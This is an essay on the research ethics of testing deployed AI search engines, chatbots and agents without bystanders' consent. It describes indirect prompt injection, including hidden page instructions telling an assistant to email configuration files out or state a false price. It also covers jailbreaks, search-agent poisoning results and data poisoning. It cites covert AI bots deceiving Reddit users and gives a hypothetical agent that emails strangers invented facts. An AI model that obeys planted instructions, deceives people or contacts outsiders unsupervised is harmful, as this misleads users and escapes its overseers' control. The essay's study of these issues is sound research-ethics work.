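# Research ethics of testing live AI and web systems

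## What live testing is, whom it can affect and which principles apply

In AI research, live testing means experimenting on a deployed service while people outside the research team are using it. Researchers do this to find out whether an attacker could use a chatbot, an AI search engine or a software agent to harm its users, or could get past the limits set by its maker. The other people using the service have not agreed to take part in an experiment and usually do not know that one is happening. Computer security researchers have debated experimenting without consent since the 1980s, and AI researchers now have the same debate, using many of the same terms.

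*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small test that contains most of the elements of live testing. In September 2026, Saxton published a fake council web page about bin collections. Human visitors saw an annual price of £52, but the page also contained six hidden instructions to any AI assistant that read it. One told the assistant to email Saxton's configuration files to an outside address, and another told it to tell him that the service was free. Saxton then asked his own AI system about the bins. Four of the six instructions reached the model because the software that fetched the page kept the words and ignored the styling that hid most of them from people.

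Saxton put the question to his own system. Suppose he had instead put it to a public AI search engine that residents of a real district also use. This variant, called the bin-page test below, would be a live test.

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to its input. A chatbot is a language model with a conversation window. An AI search engine takes the user's question, searches the web, fetches some pages, passes their text to a language model along with the question, and shows the model's answer, usually with links. The model receives the question and the pages as one long run of text, and it cannot reliably tell the user's request from a sentence that a stranger put on a page.

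Indirect prompt injection exploits that gap. The attacker hides instructions in a page or file that an AI system will read, hoping the system will follow them as if they came from its user. The attack may make a search engine give a wrong answer. It may also cause a wrong action if the target is an agent, an AI system that can also send email, run commands or spend money. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security firm Zscaler had found criminals hiding text on websites to try to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

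A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its provider has trained or configured it to refuse. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the target in indirect prompt injection, although people often group jailbreaks and prompt injection together. Researchers who study jailbreaks often use an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests to a model without a person typing them. One researcher can send thousands of prompts overnight this way, which can burden whoever runs the servers.

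### What counts as live

The usual alternative to live testing is a replica, a copy or simulation of the service that the researchers run themselves and that no outsider uses. A team can connect a page fetcher to a language model, feed it planted pages and break it as often as they like. But a replica may not behave like the original, because providers keep much of their filtering and ranking private. An experiment can also be only partly live. Saxton's own system was ethically close to a replica, because nobody else was relying on its answers, but he published the page, and other people's machines can access a published page unless its owner takes steps to keep them out.

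*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a study that used both live websites and live AI search tools. The researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that such tools tend to cite, and four English-web tools cited it within a week. Their material on other topics was mostly not picked up. Ordinary posts without hidden instructions were enough to put the invented concept into public answers.

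USENIX, the association behind one of the main computer security conferences, treats testing through an API as an experiment on a live service in its 2025 ethics guidelines. Such testing may look more private, since each conversation is separate and no stranger reads the model's reply, but the requests use the provider's computing time, may take up its staff's attention, and run on machines that other customers depend on.

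In passive measurement, the researcher collects and studies what is already on the web without testing the service itself. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) is an example, covering how common injected instructions are on web pages, what techniques their writers use and what they are after. Such research can show that attackers are trying, but a further experiment is needed to show that a particular search engine would follow their instructions.

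Providers also pay people to attack their products, by hiring a team before a release or by rewarding outsiders who report flaws. These tests differ because the provider has agreed to them and set the limits. The provider may also supply a separate copy to attack, in which case the test isn't live. If the invitation covers the public service, the provider has agreed for itself, but it is unclear whether it could agree on behalf of its customers.

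### Who can get hurt

*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) addresses that last question. It is a set of US guidelines for research on information technology, written by a working group of computer scientists, lawyers and officials. Under these guidelines, a provider may sometimes stand in for its customers when a researcher cannot practicably ask each of them, but the researcher should first systematically list everyone with something at stake. For a live test of an AI system, the list is roughly as follows.

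| Who | What they can suffer | In the bin-page test |
|---|---|---|
| Other users | False answers, loss of privacy, a slower service, or an agent that acts against them | A resident reads that collection is free and doesn't pay |
| The provider | Computing costs, wasted staff time, corrupted data, damage to its name | Engineers spend a day chasing what looks like a real attack |
| Site owners | Impersonation, misuse of their pages, complaints from their own visitors | The real council answers calls about a price it never set |
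| People named in test content | False statements about them, exposure, unwanted contact | An official whose name the researcher used for realism becomes the source of the false price |
| The research team | Legal trouble, loss of accounts, damage to careers, distress from what they read | The provider suspends the researcher's account |

*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Davis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides stakeholders into direct and indirect. Direct stakeholders, including the research team, take part in the research or deal with it first-hand. Indirect stakeholders are affected by its downstream effects. The guide's sample table lists a system's end users as indirect stakeholders, along with the general public. That classification is a little uncomfortable for a live AI test, since users are the people most likely to act on a false answer and the least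 likely to learn where it came from.

Researchers can easily forget the people named in test content. Davis and colleagues have a category for people whose personal data appears in a study's datasets, but someone whose name a researcher puts in a fake page may have supplied no data and have no other connection with the study. Researchers can also easily overlook the risks to themselves, because they chose to take them. USENIX gives the examples of researchers who must read a great deal of hate speech to study it, and a researcher whose internet provider draws the wrong conclusions when they crawl disreputable websites from home.

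Both Davis and colleagues and *The Menlo Report* also list attackers as stakeholders, though nobody owes them protection from the experiment. They are included because they read published results, and a paper that explains a flaw too well can help them before it helps anyone else.

These harms differ from the older kind in speed and scale. Bailey, Dittrich and Kenneally (2013), in *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research*, the companion to *The Menlo Report*, compare a computer experiment with drawing blood in a drug trial. In the trial, the patient is in the room and has signed a form. A trial has hundreds or thousands of patients and proceeds at human speed, so a doctor who sees something wrong can stop it before most of them have had the injection. An experiment on a network can reach millions of machines in seconds, and the researcher may never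 find out whose they were.

### From Belmont to the botnets

The principles come from medical research. After the trial of Nazi doctors, the Nuremberg Code of 1947 called for voluntary, informed consent to medical experiments. In the United States, the decisive scandal was the Tuskegee study, in which doctors observed the course of syphilis in poor Black men from 1932 until 1972 and withheld penicillin long after they knew it worked. Congress responded in 1974 by creating a national commission, whose work appeared in 1979 as the Belmont Report. The US health department, HHS, still publishes the report.

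The Belmont Report sets out three principles. Respect for persons requires researchers to treat people as able to decide for themselves and to protect those who can't. Withholding information that someone needs to make a considered judgment is disrespectful unless there is a compelling reason for it. Beneficence requires researchers to do no harm, and to maximize possible benefits and minimize possible harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The commissioners acknowledged that these principles would not settle every case beyond dispute. US regulations later built on the principles, and those regulations are the basis for the institutional review boards (IRBs) that review research on human subjects at universities and hospitals.

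For a long time, computer scientists could ignore most of research ethics on the grounds that they studied machines. Botnets made that harder. A botnet is a set of computers, sometimes hundreds of thousands, that a criminal has infected and controls remotely while their owners keep using them. By 2008, researchers had learned to infiltrate botnets. One team got into the Storm botnet and altered the spam passing through it to measure how often people bought what it advertised. Researchers at the firm TippingPoint gained control of the Kraken botnet, which had 400,000 machines, and one of them said they were a click away from cutting it off from its operators.

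In January 2009 a group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, took over the Torpig botnet by registering two web addresses that the infected machines were going to contact. As Bailey and colleagues recount, the group held it for ten days and collected more than 70 gigabytes of stolen data, including the login details of 8,310 accounts at banks and other companies. They passed the data to internet providers and the authorities, but chose not to disable the infection for fear of unforeseen side effects. Two months later the BBC technology programme *Click*, which was less cautious, bought the use of a botnet, sent spam to its own test accounts, left messages on strangers' computers and then disabled the malicious software. A law firm suggested that this had broken the UK's Computer Misuse Act, and the BBC replied that the demonstration was strongly in the public interest.

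It is unclear whether the researchers who held back acted any better than the journalists who cleaned up. *Towards Community Standards for Ethical Behavior in Computer Security Research* (Dittrich, Bailey and Dietrich, April 2009) describes the dilemma. Someone who controls a botnet could perhaps disinfect every machine in it, but only by altering and possibly restarting thousands of computers blind, without their owners' knowledge. Refusing to act leaves the criminals in charge. Dittrich, Bailey and Dietrich found no accepted framework for making this decision and no accepted body to make it. The bin-page test is much milder, but it also affects someone who merely happened to be using the machine, when the researcher's concern is with an attacker or a flaw.

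These disputes were one source of *The Menlo Report*. For *Ethics governance development*, Finn and Shilton (2023) interviewed eleven of the fifteen people named in the report, who largely agreed that no single catastrophe had prompted it. Botnet takeovers were one of several worries. Researchers had de-anonymised a dataset that colleagues had shared with them as anonymous. Others had recorded traffic on Tor, a network people use to stay anonymous, and so created records that a court could demand. Passive measurement like this can also wrong people. The project also grew out of a government programme for sharing network data, which needed rules for practical reasons. The project's members were mostly computer scientists and lawyers, with few ethicists and no representative of the public, which is a real weakness in a document about the interests of bystanders.

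### The four principles

*The Menlo Report* keeps Belmont's three principles and adds one, but its more important change may be to whom they protect. US regulations define a human subject, roughly, as a living person about whom a researcher obtains data through interaction or intervention, or obtains identifiable private information. In the bin-page test, the researcher collects nothing about the resident who reads the false price, so on a narrow reading the study has no human subjects. The Menlo group proposed asking instead whether the research could harm people, even those who are not formally human subjects.

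*The Menlo Report* extends respect for persons to individuals "who are not targets of research yet are impacted". The resident who asks an AI search engine about bins has agreed only to use a search engine, so the researcher must either keep the planted page away from that resident or have a very good reason for not doing so.

Beneficence requires researchers to look for risks to everyone on the list, reduce them, and prepare for harms that occur anyway, but not to eliminate all risk. For the bin page, reducing risk means asking whether a false price is necessary, since an instruction to add a meaningless word to the answer would reveal the same flaw.

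Under the principle of justice, researchers may not single out a group because it is convenient. If a researcher imitates a particular council because its website is easy to copy, the residents of that district bear all the risk, while everyone benefits from a safer search engine.

Under the added principle, respect for law and public interest, researchers should check the law, be open about their methods and results, and be accountable for what they do. The researcher who wrote the bin page should find out before publishing it whether impersonating a council is lawful and whether the provider's terms allow the test, and should later report what he did under his own name. Finn and Shilton describe this principle as a compromise between members who wanted to treat network data as data about people and members who thought existing law gave enough protection. The compromise shows in the text,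 which gives researchers little help when law and public interest conflict, as they can.

### Weighing harms and respecting rights

Beneficence and respect for persons rest on different ideas of what makes an act wrong. Consequentialists add up the likely good and bad for everyone and choose the option with the best balance. Deontologists start from what each person is owed, such as privacy or a say in what happens to them, and hold that a researcher can wrong someone without hurting them. Most bad experiments are wrong on both views. For example, a live test that tells residents a false price costs some of them money and uses all of them without their consent.

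*Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) describes a case in which respecting rights and weighing harms favour different choices. Researchers find a flaw in a wireless medical implant and must decide whether to disclose it. Nobody can repair the device because the manufacturer has gone out of business, and by stipulation no attacker will ever exploit the flaw. A rights view favours disclosure because patients have a right to know about the devices in their bodies. Weighing harms favours silence, which would harm nobody, because disclosure might alarm some patients into having the implant removed and losing a treatment that was helping them.

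The two views also disagree about the bin-page test, but with their positions reversed. Suppose the hidden instruction asks only for a meaningless word, forty residents see it and don't mind, and the provider fixes the flaw a week later. On the weighing view, the test is easy to justify because it does almost no harm and protects everyone who uses the service. On the rights view, it is still wrong because forty people took part in an experiment without being told. Even if someone asked them afterwards and they said they didn't mind, they had not agreed to take part. A strict version of this view would rule out much live testing, since researchers often cannot identify the bystanders, let alone ask them. Whether necessity can ever excuse going ahead is a separate argument. The weighing view has its own weakness here, because the person who estimates the harm is usually the researcher, who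 wants the result and so has a strong reason to underestimate it.

*The Menlo Report* draws on both approaches, and Kohno and colleagues decline to choose between them. They observe that committees reviewing security papers sometimes deadlock because some members are counting harms while others are defending rights, and neither side has noticed the difference. They also warn against deciding first and choosing the framework afterwards. If the two approaches lead to different conclusions about the bin-page test, the researcher planning it should state which one they followed and why, as USENIX asks of its authors.

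## When testing on people who have not agreed can be justified

Researchers who test live systems without asking the people they may affect tend to defend it in much the same way. They could not have learned the answer otherwise, the answer will make people safer, and nobody will come to any real harm. Written out in full, the defence has four premises:

1. Necessity: no replica or other harmless method can answer the question.
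2. Benefit: the answer will help protect people.
3. Low risk: the risk to bystanders is small, and the researchers have reduced it as far as possible.
4. Rights: testing without the bystanders' consent violates nobody's rights.

On the weighing view, a test is justified if it is necessary, beneficial and low-risk. On the rights view, it must also not violate anyone's rights. In practice, researchers often argue at length that the risk is low and then treat the question of rights as settled.

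### Could a replica answer the question?

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAFESEARCH*, tested how search agents handle bad search results without putting anything on the web. They placed their own software between the language model and its search tool. When the agent ran a search, the software fetched the top five real results from Google, added one page that another language model had written for the test, and gave the agent all six. The public cannot come across the extra page because it exists only inside the experiment.

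The team built 300 test cases, 60 for each of five kinds of bad page: hidden instructions, misinformation, advertising, bias, and content that leads to harmful output. The user's question is always harmless. At most one bad page appears, and only in the agent's first search, so the agent can still find better sources afterwards. A language model then checks the agent's answer against a list of signs that the bad page has worked. Two human reviewers rechecked 200 of these verdicts and agreed with 96% and 98% of them.

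GPT-4.1-mini did worst. In the simplest set-up, where the model answers from search results for the user's exact question, it gave unsafe answers in 90.5% of trials. This fell to 77.8% when the model could choose its own searches, and to 57.4% in a "deep research" set-up that splits up the question and searches several times. GPT-5 gave unsafe answers in 18.4% of trials in the simplest set-up and 5.0% when it chose its own searches. Without the planted page, the average rate of unsafe answers across all agents was 0.81%, so the page was almost always the cause. These are 2025 models, so the percentages are a poor guide to the services people use in late 2026, but anyone can run the same test on a newer model.

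The team considered a live test but rejected it because they would have had to use spammers' tricks to push a bad page up Google's real rankings, where other people searching for the same thing would have seen it too. They also considered asking real search agents many questions and inspecting the answers. That harms nobody, but if none of the results contain hidden instructions, the researcher learns nothing about how the agent would respond to them. The team did use observation to show that the problem exists. Of 8,933 top-ranked results, 380 came from content farms or similar sites, and turning search on changed an agent's yes-or-no answer 46 times across 1,000 health questions.

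A simulation like this shows what a model does after it reads a bad page, but not whether the provider's own ranking and filtering would have let the page through. When Dong and colleagues added a simple filter of their own, the attacks succeeded about half as often. They had to leave out commercial search agents because an outsider can't insert a page into a closed product's search tool. They think such products are unlikely to be immune, since similar models read the pages. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured it this way.

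Whether a live test is necessary therefore depends on how the researcher words the question. If the researcher with the bin page wants to know whether language models follow instructions hidden in council websites, a replica is enough. If he wants to know whether a particular search engine, as the public uses it today, follows them, he needs the live service or the provider's help. The narrower question is worth asking because people use products, not bare models. But he should first find out whether the provider would run the test itself, as Dong and colleagues suggest providers could, and whether a test website that ordinary searches never reach would be enough. After that, he will usually need a much smaller live test than he first planned.

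Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, argues more broadly for testing outside the laboratory. A benchmark, a standard test of a model's performance, can measure only abilities that somebody thought to test. Its results may not carry over to a school or an office where people use the model in ways nobody planned for. This problem is worse with large models because even their makers can't fully explain or predict what they do. Mollen also reports the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's argument that a small, closely watched trial will do less damage than a general release.

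Testing without consent is easier to justify for trials of new systems than for attacks on existing ones. A school that tries a chatbot on one class does so before a wider release that might otherwise go badly. A live attack targets a service that millions of people may already use. It adds slightly to the risk they already face, and it makes up for that only if somebody then fixes the flaw.

### Who would act on the answer

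Finding a flaw protects people only if someone who can act on the finding does so. Researchers tend to spend little time on the premise that testing benefits people, because knowing about a flaw seems obviously better than not knowing. Mollen points out that organisations trying out a language model often only pay for access to it, so they can stop using it but can't repair it. Even its developer may be unable to correct one fault the way a carmaker can redesign a part.

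A live test has more benefit when engineers can act on what it finds. If it shows that a search engine's filter misses text in a certain kind of hidden element, they can fix that quickly, but they probably already know that the engine can be fooled. The benefit also shrinks each time a test is repeated. USENIX warns authors that an experiment's benefits may no longer outweigh its harms once earlier studies have taught people most of what it could show.

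### Encore and the size of the risk

*Encore* (Burnett and Feamster, 2015) measured internet censorship through the browsers of people who didn't know they were helping. Website owners agreed to add one line of code to their pages. When someone visited such a page, the code made their browser try to load something from a site that a government might be blocking and report whether it had succeeded, without showing the visitor anything. Between May 2014 and January 2015, with at least 17 site owners taking part, the researchers recorded 141,626 measurements from 88,260 internet addresses in 170 countries. At least 1,000 measurements came from China, and more than 100 from each of Iran, Egypt and Saudi Arabia.

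The censor may also be keeping records, which could put users at risk. If a browser in Tehran requests a banned page, the authorities cannot easily tell whether its owner meant to visit it.

Burnett and Feamster reduced this risk in stages. When they began collecting data in March 2014, their code tested more than 300 web addresses. In April they restricted it to the small icons that websites display in browser tabs, because they were getting too little data on each address. In May, out of ethical concern, they restricted it further, to icons on a few sites. Their published tests of real censorship covered only Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. Browsers routinely contact those three sites without their users' permission, because so many other pages carry a "like" button or an embedded video, and the researchers reasoned that one more request would add little danger.

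This is an appeal to minimal risk, a term in US research rules for risk no greater than people meet in daily life. It is a good defence of the final version, but not of the first weeks, when visitors' browsers were requesting addresses from the longer list. The researchers admitted that nobody had reliable information on how dangerous such requests were in different countries, so they couldn't have known at the time that the risk was small. They were also rather late in discussing the project with an ethics researcher at Oxford, starting in the same month that they began collecting data.

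Narayanan and Zevenbergen, in *No Encore for Encore?*, also question the comparison with ordinary browsing. Advertisers secretly make people's browsers contact all sorts of sites, but most people dislike this and never agreed to it. If researchers may do whatever advertisers do, standards can only fall. The same objection applies to a researcher who says that one false bin price makes no difference because the web is already full of false pages. Narayanan and Zevenbergen do include evidence in Encore's defence, quoting the leader of the Tor Project as saying that people who merely read banned material seldom suffer for it.

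Making Encore safer also made it less useful. Its published results confirmed that Pakistan, Iran and China blocked YouTube, and that China and Iran blocked Twitter and Facebook, all of which was already well known. The researchers would have learned more by testing the websites of human rights groups, but those addresses were the most likely to get a visitor into trouble. A team that keeps the risk low in this way may give up much of the benefit.

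A benefit can justify putting strangers at risk only if it comes from the part of the study that involves them. In *Encore* (2014), an earlier version of the paper, Burnett and Feamster argued that their work would produce new data about censorship if wider use turned out to be acceptable. If it didn't, they had at least shown that attackers could do the same thing and that browser makers might need to tighten their rules. But they could have warned browser makers by describing the method and testing it on their own machines.

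SIGCOMM, a leading networking conference, accepted the Encore paper but printed a statement from its programme committee at the top. The committee did not endorse the technique or the experiments. It proposed that researchers should in future not subject users to "an appreciable risk of substantial harm" without informed consent. That rule would still permit much live testing, since many tests can do only trivial harm. People who accepted the rule could still disagree about whether Encore met it, because they disagreed about how dangerous Encore was.

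### What USENIX asks of a live test

USENIX's ethics guidelines now cover experiments on live systems without informed consent. Before starting, researchers must carefully analyse what could go wrong for the provider and for other users of the service.

Besides the provider's costs, the clause mentions corrupted system state. State is the information a system stores, and a test corrupts it by leaving behind something that affects later users, such as a false page in a search index or a planted sentence in an agent's memory. If somebody posts about an invented disease online to see whether chatbots repeat it, the posts can do this kind of damage long after the study ends.

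Researchers must then look for ways to reduce even small risks. They should consider a smaller experiment and other methods, including ones that are harder to carry out. When they publish, they have to explain why they needed the live system, what they did to limit the harm, which risks remained, and why they couldn't remove them.

Asking for smaller experiments goes against the habits of computer science. Narayanan and Zevenbergen observe that computer scientists admire a method that reaches more machines with no extra work, while researchers who experiment on people try to use the fewest subjects that will give a reliable result. Computer scientists would therefore see Encore's 88,260 addresses as an achievement, while medical researchers would worry that the number was so large.

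The clause also rules out the excuse that someone else has done it before, because the earlier study may have differed in a detail that matters. For example, the researcher with the bin page can't justify a live test by pointing to Saxton's original, because Saxton questioned only his own system.

The phrase "as far as possible" leaves a lot to judgment. For *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement*, Amin, Athar and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 members of a European research group, some of whom scan large parts of the internet. These researchers test in a laboratory first, send their requests slowly, and publish contact details so that network operators can reach them with complaints. They didn't think these steps removed all harm. Most relied more on mentors and colleagues than on written guidelines to judge when they had done enough.

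### Consent and what can replace it

A person gives informed consent when they understand what researchers propose to do, including the risks, and freely agree to it. Researchers who test live systems can hardly ever get this from everyone. One researcher whom Amin and colleagues interviewed had scanned the whole internet, and estimated that asking permission would have meant contacting the administrators of 60,000 networks and waiting years for replies.

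Burnett and Feamster argued that asking for consent in Encore would have been both impractical and undesirable. They would have had to explain how web browsers work to people all over the world in their own languages. Consent wouldn't have made anyone safer, and it might have made some people less safe, because a visitor who had agreed could no longer honestly say that the browser had acted without their knowledge. Narayanan and Zevenbergen reply that such a denial may not help much in a country without fair trials.

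A more basic problem with this argument is that it treats consent as a safety measure. The main purpose of consent is to let people decide which risks to take and whose project to serve. A visitor might refuse to take part in a safe study because they dislike its politics. The SIGCOMM committee believed that most people living under censorship would have refused to take part in Encore.

Research ethics has some substitutes for individual consent. A representative can agree on behalf of a group, or an IRB can waive the requirement. Under US rules, researchers who only observe what people do in public don't need consent. Some of the network researchers spoke of implied consent, meaning that people who take part in an activity agree to whatever is normal in it. This is the weakest substitute because it is so easy to apply too broadly. People who use an AI search engine know that it sometimes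 gets things wrong, but they haven't agreed to let a researcher mislead them on purpose.

None of this quite shows that a live test violates nobody's rights. Philosophers sometimes distinguish between infringing a right and violating it. In a standard example, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and survives by burning the furniture. The hiker infringes the owner's rights, but most people think the hiker acted permissibly and should pay for the furniture. If a live test without consent can be justified, it is probably justified this way. The fourth premise would then be that the test infringes no right without a good enough reason.

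That version is easier to defend, but the researcher must meet the same conditions as the hiker. The need must be serious, there must be no other way to meet it, and the researcher must compensate for the damage. The last condition is often impossible to satisfy because, as Mollen notes, researchers can't compensate people they have harmed if they can't identify them.

It also matters whether the experiment needs people. Narayanan and Zevenbergen describe a question proposed by the computer scientist Simson Garfinkel: would the experiment still be useful if a random process, instead of a human, had generated the data? The bin-page test would be, since the researcher types the question himself and a resident who sees the answer contributes nothing to the experiment. He can therefore try to keep residents out altogether, and any resident who gets through does so by accident. In two well-known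 studies, the researchers could not have kept people out, because they were studying people's reactions.

### Three patches for Linux

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Contributors email in small changes called patches, and maintainers, many of them volunteers, review them. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether someone could get a security flaw past the maintainers by submitting patches that appeared to fix a minor bug but introduced a worse one. They called these patches hypocrite commits.

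Wu and Lu (2020) report in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* that they wrote three flawed patches, each under five lines long, and emailed them to the Linux maintainers. As soon as a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, the researchers pointed out the flaw, asked the maintainer not to apply the patch, and supplied a correct one. None of the three became part of Linux. According to a timeline that the developer Pavel Machek (2021) quoted on the kernel mailing list, the researchers had sent the patches in August 2020 under false identities.

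When the study became public, Wu and Lu defended it. They said they had examined the review process rather than individual reviewers, had collected no personal data, and had put no Linux users in danger. Their IRB had decided that the study wasn't human research, although they had asked it only after critics told them to. They conceded that they had wasted the maintainers' time, but said they had kept the patches short to limit this and had not been able to think of a better method.

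A group of security professionals and academics disagreed. They objected that the developers were human subjects in a letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, to the conference that had accepted the paper. Readers debated this in the comments on *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), posted on the Linux news site LWN. One of the academics who had complained wrote that wasted time is a harm like any other, and that the researchers had made it worse by deliberately deceiving people. Another reader found talk of the Nuremberg Code absurd, since his employer regularly sent staff fake phishing emails to see who would click. Someone replied that a manager will have authorised those emails, and that employees have usually accepted terms that allow them.

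In April 2021, another batch of dubious patches arrived from the university, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, banned the university from contributing, according to HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum*. Developers reviewed all of the nearly 400 patches that people at the university had submitted since 2018. They found none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main kernel, TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reported. A commenter on LWN counted 85 developers whom the Linux Technical Advisory Board's report thanked for helping with the review.

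Wu and Lu withdrew the paper that month. In their letter (Wu and Lu, 2021), they wrote that they should have asked the community's leaders beforehand to approve the aims and methods. They didn't want to benefit from an improper study or leave it as a model for others.

Their letter is also evidence against their earlier claim that they could find no better method. The leaders could have approved the study without telling each reviewer when to expect a bad patch, much as a manager approves a phishing exercise. So testing without anyone's consent was unnecessary, and the study was riskier than it seemed. Reviewing three short patches took a few people a little time, but dozens of people spent far more time dealing with the distrust that followed. Wu and Lu's safeguards did not prevent this because they were all designed to protect the code.

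The benefit is harder to judge. *An IEEE statement on the UMN paper* (Corbet, 2021) reports that the conference's four reviewers rated the paper in the top 5% of submissions. They noted that everyone already knew a malicious contributor could try this, but thought the paper offered new insight into why it might be easier than expected. Wu and Lu also analysed 138 harmful patches that other people had submitted, to find out why reviewers miss such patches. They could have published that analysis without deceiving anybody.

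### Bots on Reddit

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. In an experiment that became public in 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-generated accounts to argue with the forum's members, who didn't know they were dealing with machines. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the accounts' comments, members objected that nobody had asked for their consent and that the forum prohibited undisclosed bots. They also objected that the accounts had assumed false identities, including professional ones and ones connected with trauma, and had tailored arguments to individuals without permission. The experiment stopped after moderators, users and Reddit's administrators protested.

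Researchers can make a serious case for secrecy in such a study. People may argue differently when they know they are arguing with a machine, so announcing the bots could change what the study measures. Persuasive AI systems are also already in use online, and the public has an interest in knowing how well they work. But these reasons justify only leaving individual comments unlabeled as they appeared. The researchers could still have asked the moderators in advance, or recruited volunteers who agreed to debate with partners who might or might not be human. Secrecy also did not require a bot to claim a trauma that nobody had suffered.

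The Reddit case also shows a limit of individual consent. Even if half of the forum's members had agreed to take part, the bots would still have broken a rule that protected the other half, and would have made everyone less sure whom they were talking to. *How Far Did They Go?* therefore suggests that researchers may need to consult a community as well as its members, disclose AI authorship, and never impersonate anyone in places meant for debate. Researchers testing a public search engine have no moderators to consult, and a provider consulted on users' behalf would have its own interests.

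*Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) mentions later field studies that used automated accounts and covert observation, and that raised similar questions even though they manipulated people less.

Most attack tests don't need to influence anyone's beliefs, but a researcher can easily drift into a study that does. He may start by testing whether a search engine will repeat the false bin price, then wonder whether residents would believe it. Studying that second question would make the residents research subjects rather than bystanders, so he should recruit people who have agreed to take part.

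### Deception and debriefing

Researchers deceive people when they lead them to believe something false about a study or hide the study from them. This isn't always wrong. Psychologists have long run experiments that would fail if the participants knew the purpose, and people can agree to take part knowing that they won't hear the whole truth until later. USENIX allows deception if the researchers have carefully considered whether it is necessary and discuss the decision in their paper. It also generally expects them to debrief participants, even when the deception was mild.

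In a debriefing, researchers tell people after a study what really happened and why. This corrects any false beliefs the study left and gives people a chance to complain. It also repairs some of the damage to trust, because people learn of the deception from the researchers rather than from the news. But the participants still did not agree beforehand, and someone who would have refused may be angrier after hearing the explanation.

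Wu and Lu corrected each patch promptly, but that was only part of a debriefing. In their account of that step, they describe telling the maintainer about the bug and the proper fix, but they don't mention telling anyone that it had been an experiment. A maintainer could have thought that a careless contributor had caught a mistake in time.

Researchers usually can't debrief users after a live test of an AI search engine, because they don't know who received the affected answers and the provider is unlikely to tell them. They should therefore avoid giving users anything that would later need correcting, which is another reason to plant a meaningless word rather than a false price. They can also put a visible notice on the planted page that explains the test and how to contact them. People who read only the AI's answer won't see this notice, so researchers still need to keep the planted page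 out of those answers.

### When the agent chooses the strangers

In the studies described so far, researchers decided whom to contact or where to place the test, but an AI agent may make those decisions itself. Suppose a team wants to see what an agent does without supervision, and gives it an email account, a web browser and a loose goal, such as raising money for a charity. The agent finds the addresses of two hundred journalists and charity workers who have not heard of the experiment, and emails all of them. Some of the emails contain invented facts.

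The team could have foreseen the emails, even if they didn't intend them, because they gave the agent an account that could reach anyone and a goal that many humans would pursue by writing to strangers. They may still feel that they haven't experimented on the recipients, since nobody told the agent to write to them.

They could also have learned most of what they wanted from a replica. If they had connected the account to a mail server that accepts every message but delivers none, they would have seen whether the agent writes to strangers, how often, and what it tells them. This setup produces no replies, and an agent that never gets an answer may start to behave differently, so they could have recruited volunteers to play the strangers and write back.

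Each recipient loses perhaps a minute, which is less than the Linux maintainers lost. A journalist who believes one of the invented facts could lose much more. The team can at least debrief everyone here, because it has all the addresses, although this means sending two hundred people a second unsolicited email.

The team's best argument is that businesses already let software send unwanted email without ethics review. If researchers hold back, the companies that sell agents may be the only ones who know how agents behave in real use. Mollen worries about this concentration of knowledge, and it would be a real loss. But Narayanan and Zevenbergen's reply about advertisers also applies here. Researchers may use the same tools as a business and still have different obligations.

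A sensible rule would be to hold every message to someone outside the study until a member of the research team has read and approved it. This makes the agent less independent, which is a problem if the researchers want to study its independence. But they can claim to be surprised only by the first email. If they see it go out and leave the email account open, they have decided to let the agent contact strangers, and they are as responsible for any later emails as if they had sent them themselves.

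## How test content contaminates the public web

Contamination happens when test content spreads into search results, AI answers, training data or literature that others rely on, and even a careful researcher can cause it by accident. A false web page can spread much further than an agent's emails to strangers, because search engines copy it and AI systems answer questions from the copy.

Contamination differs from deceiving a participant because the researchers need nothing from the people who end up believing a false page. The Zurich researchers who ran bots on Reddit, by contrast, deceived the forum members whose responses they wanted to study. Their university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). One study can both deceive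 participants and contaminate the web, since a bot's comment may mislead a forum member and later enter a model's training data.

Data poisoning means deliberately putting content into training data to change what a model learns. A researcher who leaves a test page up too long can have the same effect unintentionally. People also use the term loosely. The security writer Bruce Schneier discussed a BBC reporter's hot-dog hoax in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026), but Futurism explains that the hoax worked through live web search, on a subject the training data didn't cover.

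Machine-learning researchers already use "contamination" for a different problem, in which benchmark questions leak into a model's training data. The model's score is then too high because it has seen the answers, but the leak doesn't put a false claim about the world in front of the public.

### From a web page to a footnote

Test content can spread in four steps, and deleting the original page helps less at each one.

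| Step | What happens | What deletion still achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Page to search index | A crawler, a program that follows links and copies what it finds, adds the page to a search engine's index | Almost everything, once the crawler returns and finds the page gone |
| Index to AI answer | A user asks a question, and the AI system searches the index and writes an answer from what it finds | New answers stop drawing on the page, but people who read the old ones still believe them |
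| Crawl to training data | A crawler copies the page into a collection that developers use to train models | It prevents further copies but doesn't recall those already made |
| AI answer to citation | An author takes a claim or a reference from an AI answer and puts it in a paper | A dead link may alert someone before publication, but afterwards the journal has to correct the paper |

An AI system with live search can use a planted page in an answer within a day. This is most likely when few other pages cover the subject. Few people are likely to ask about such a subject, which limits the harm. The danger is greater when the invented subject also fits a question that people ask.

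Test content takes longer to reach a model through training. Many developers train on data from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has been copying web pages since 2007. A developer may filter a false page out of the next model's data, but there is no dependable way to remove a single false fact from a finished model.

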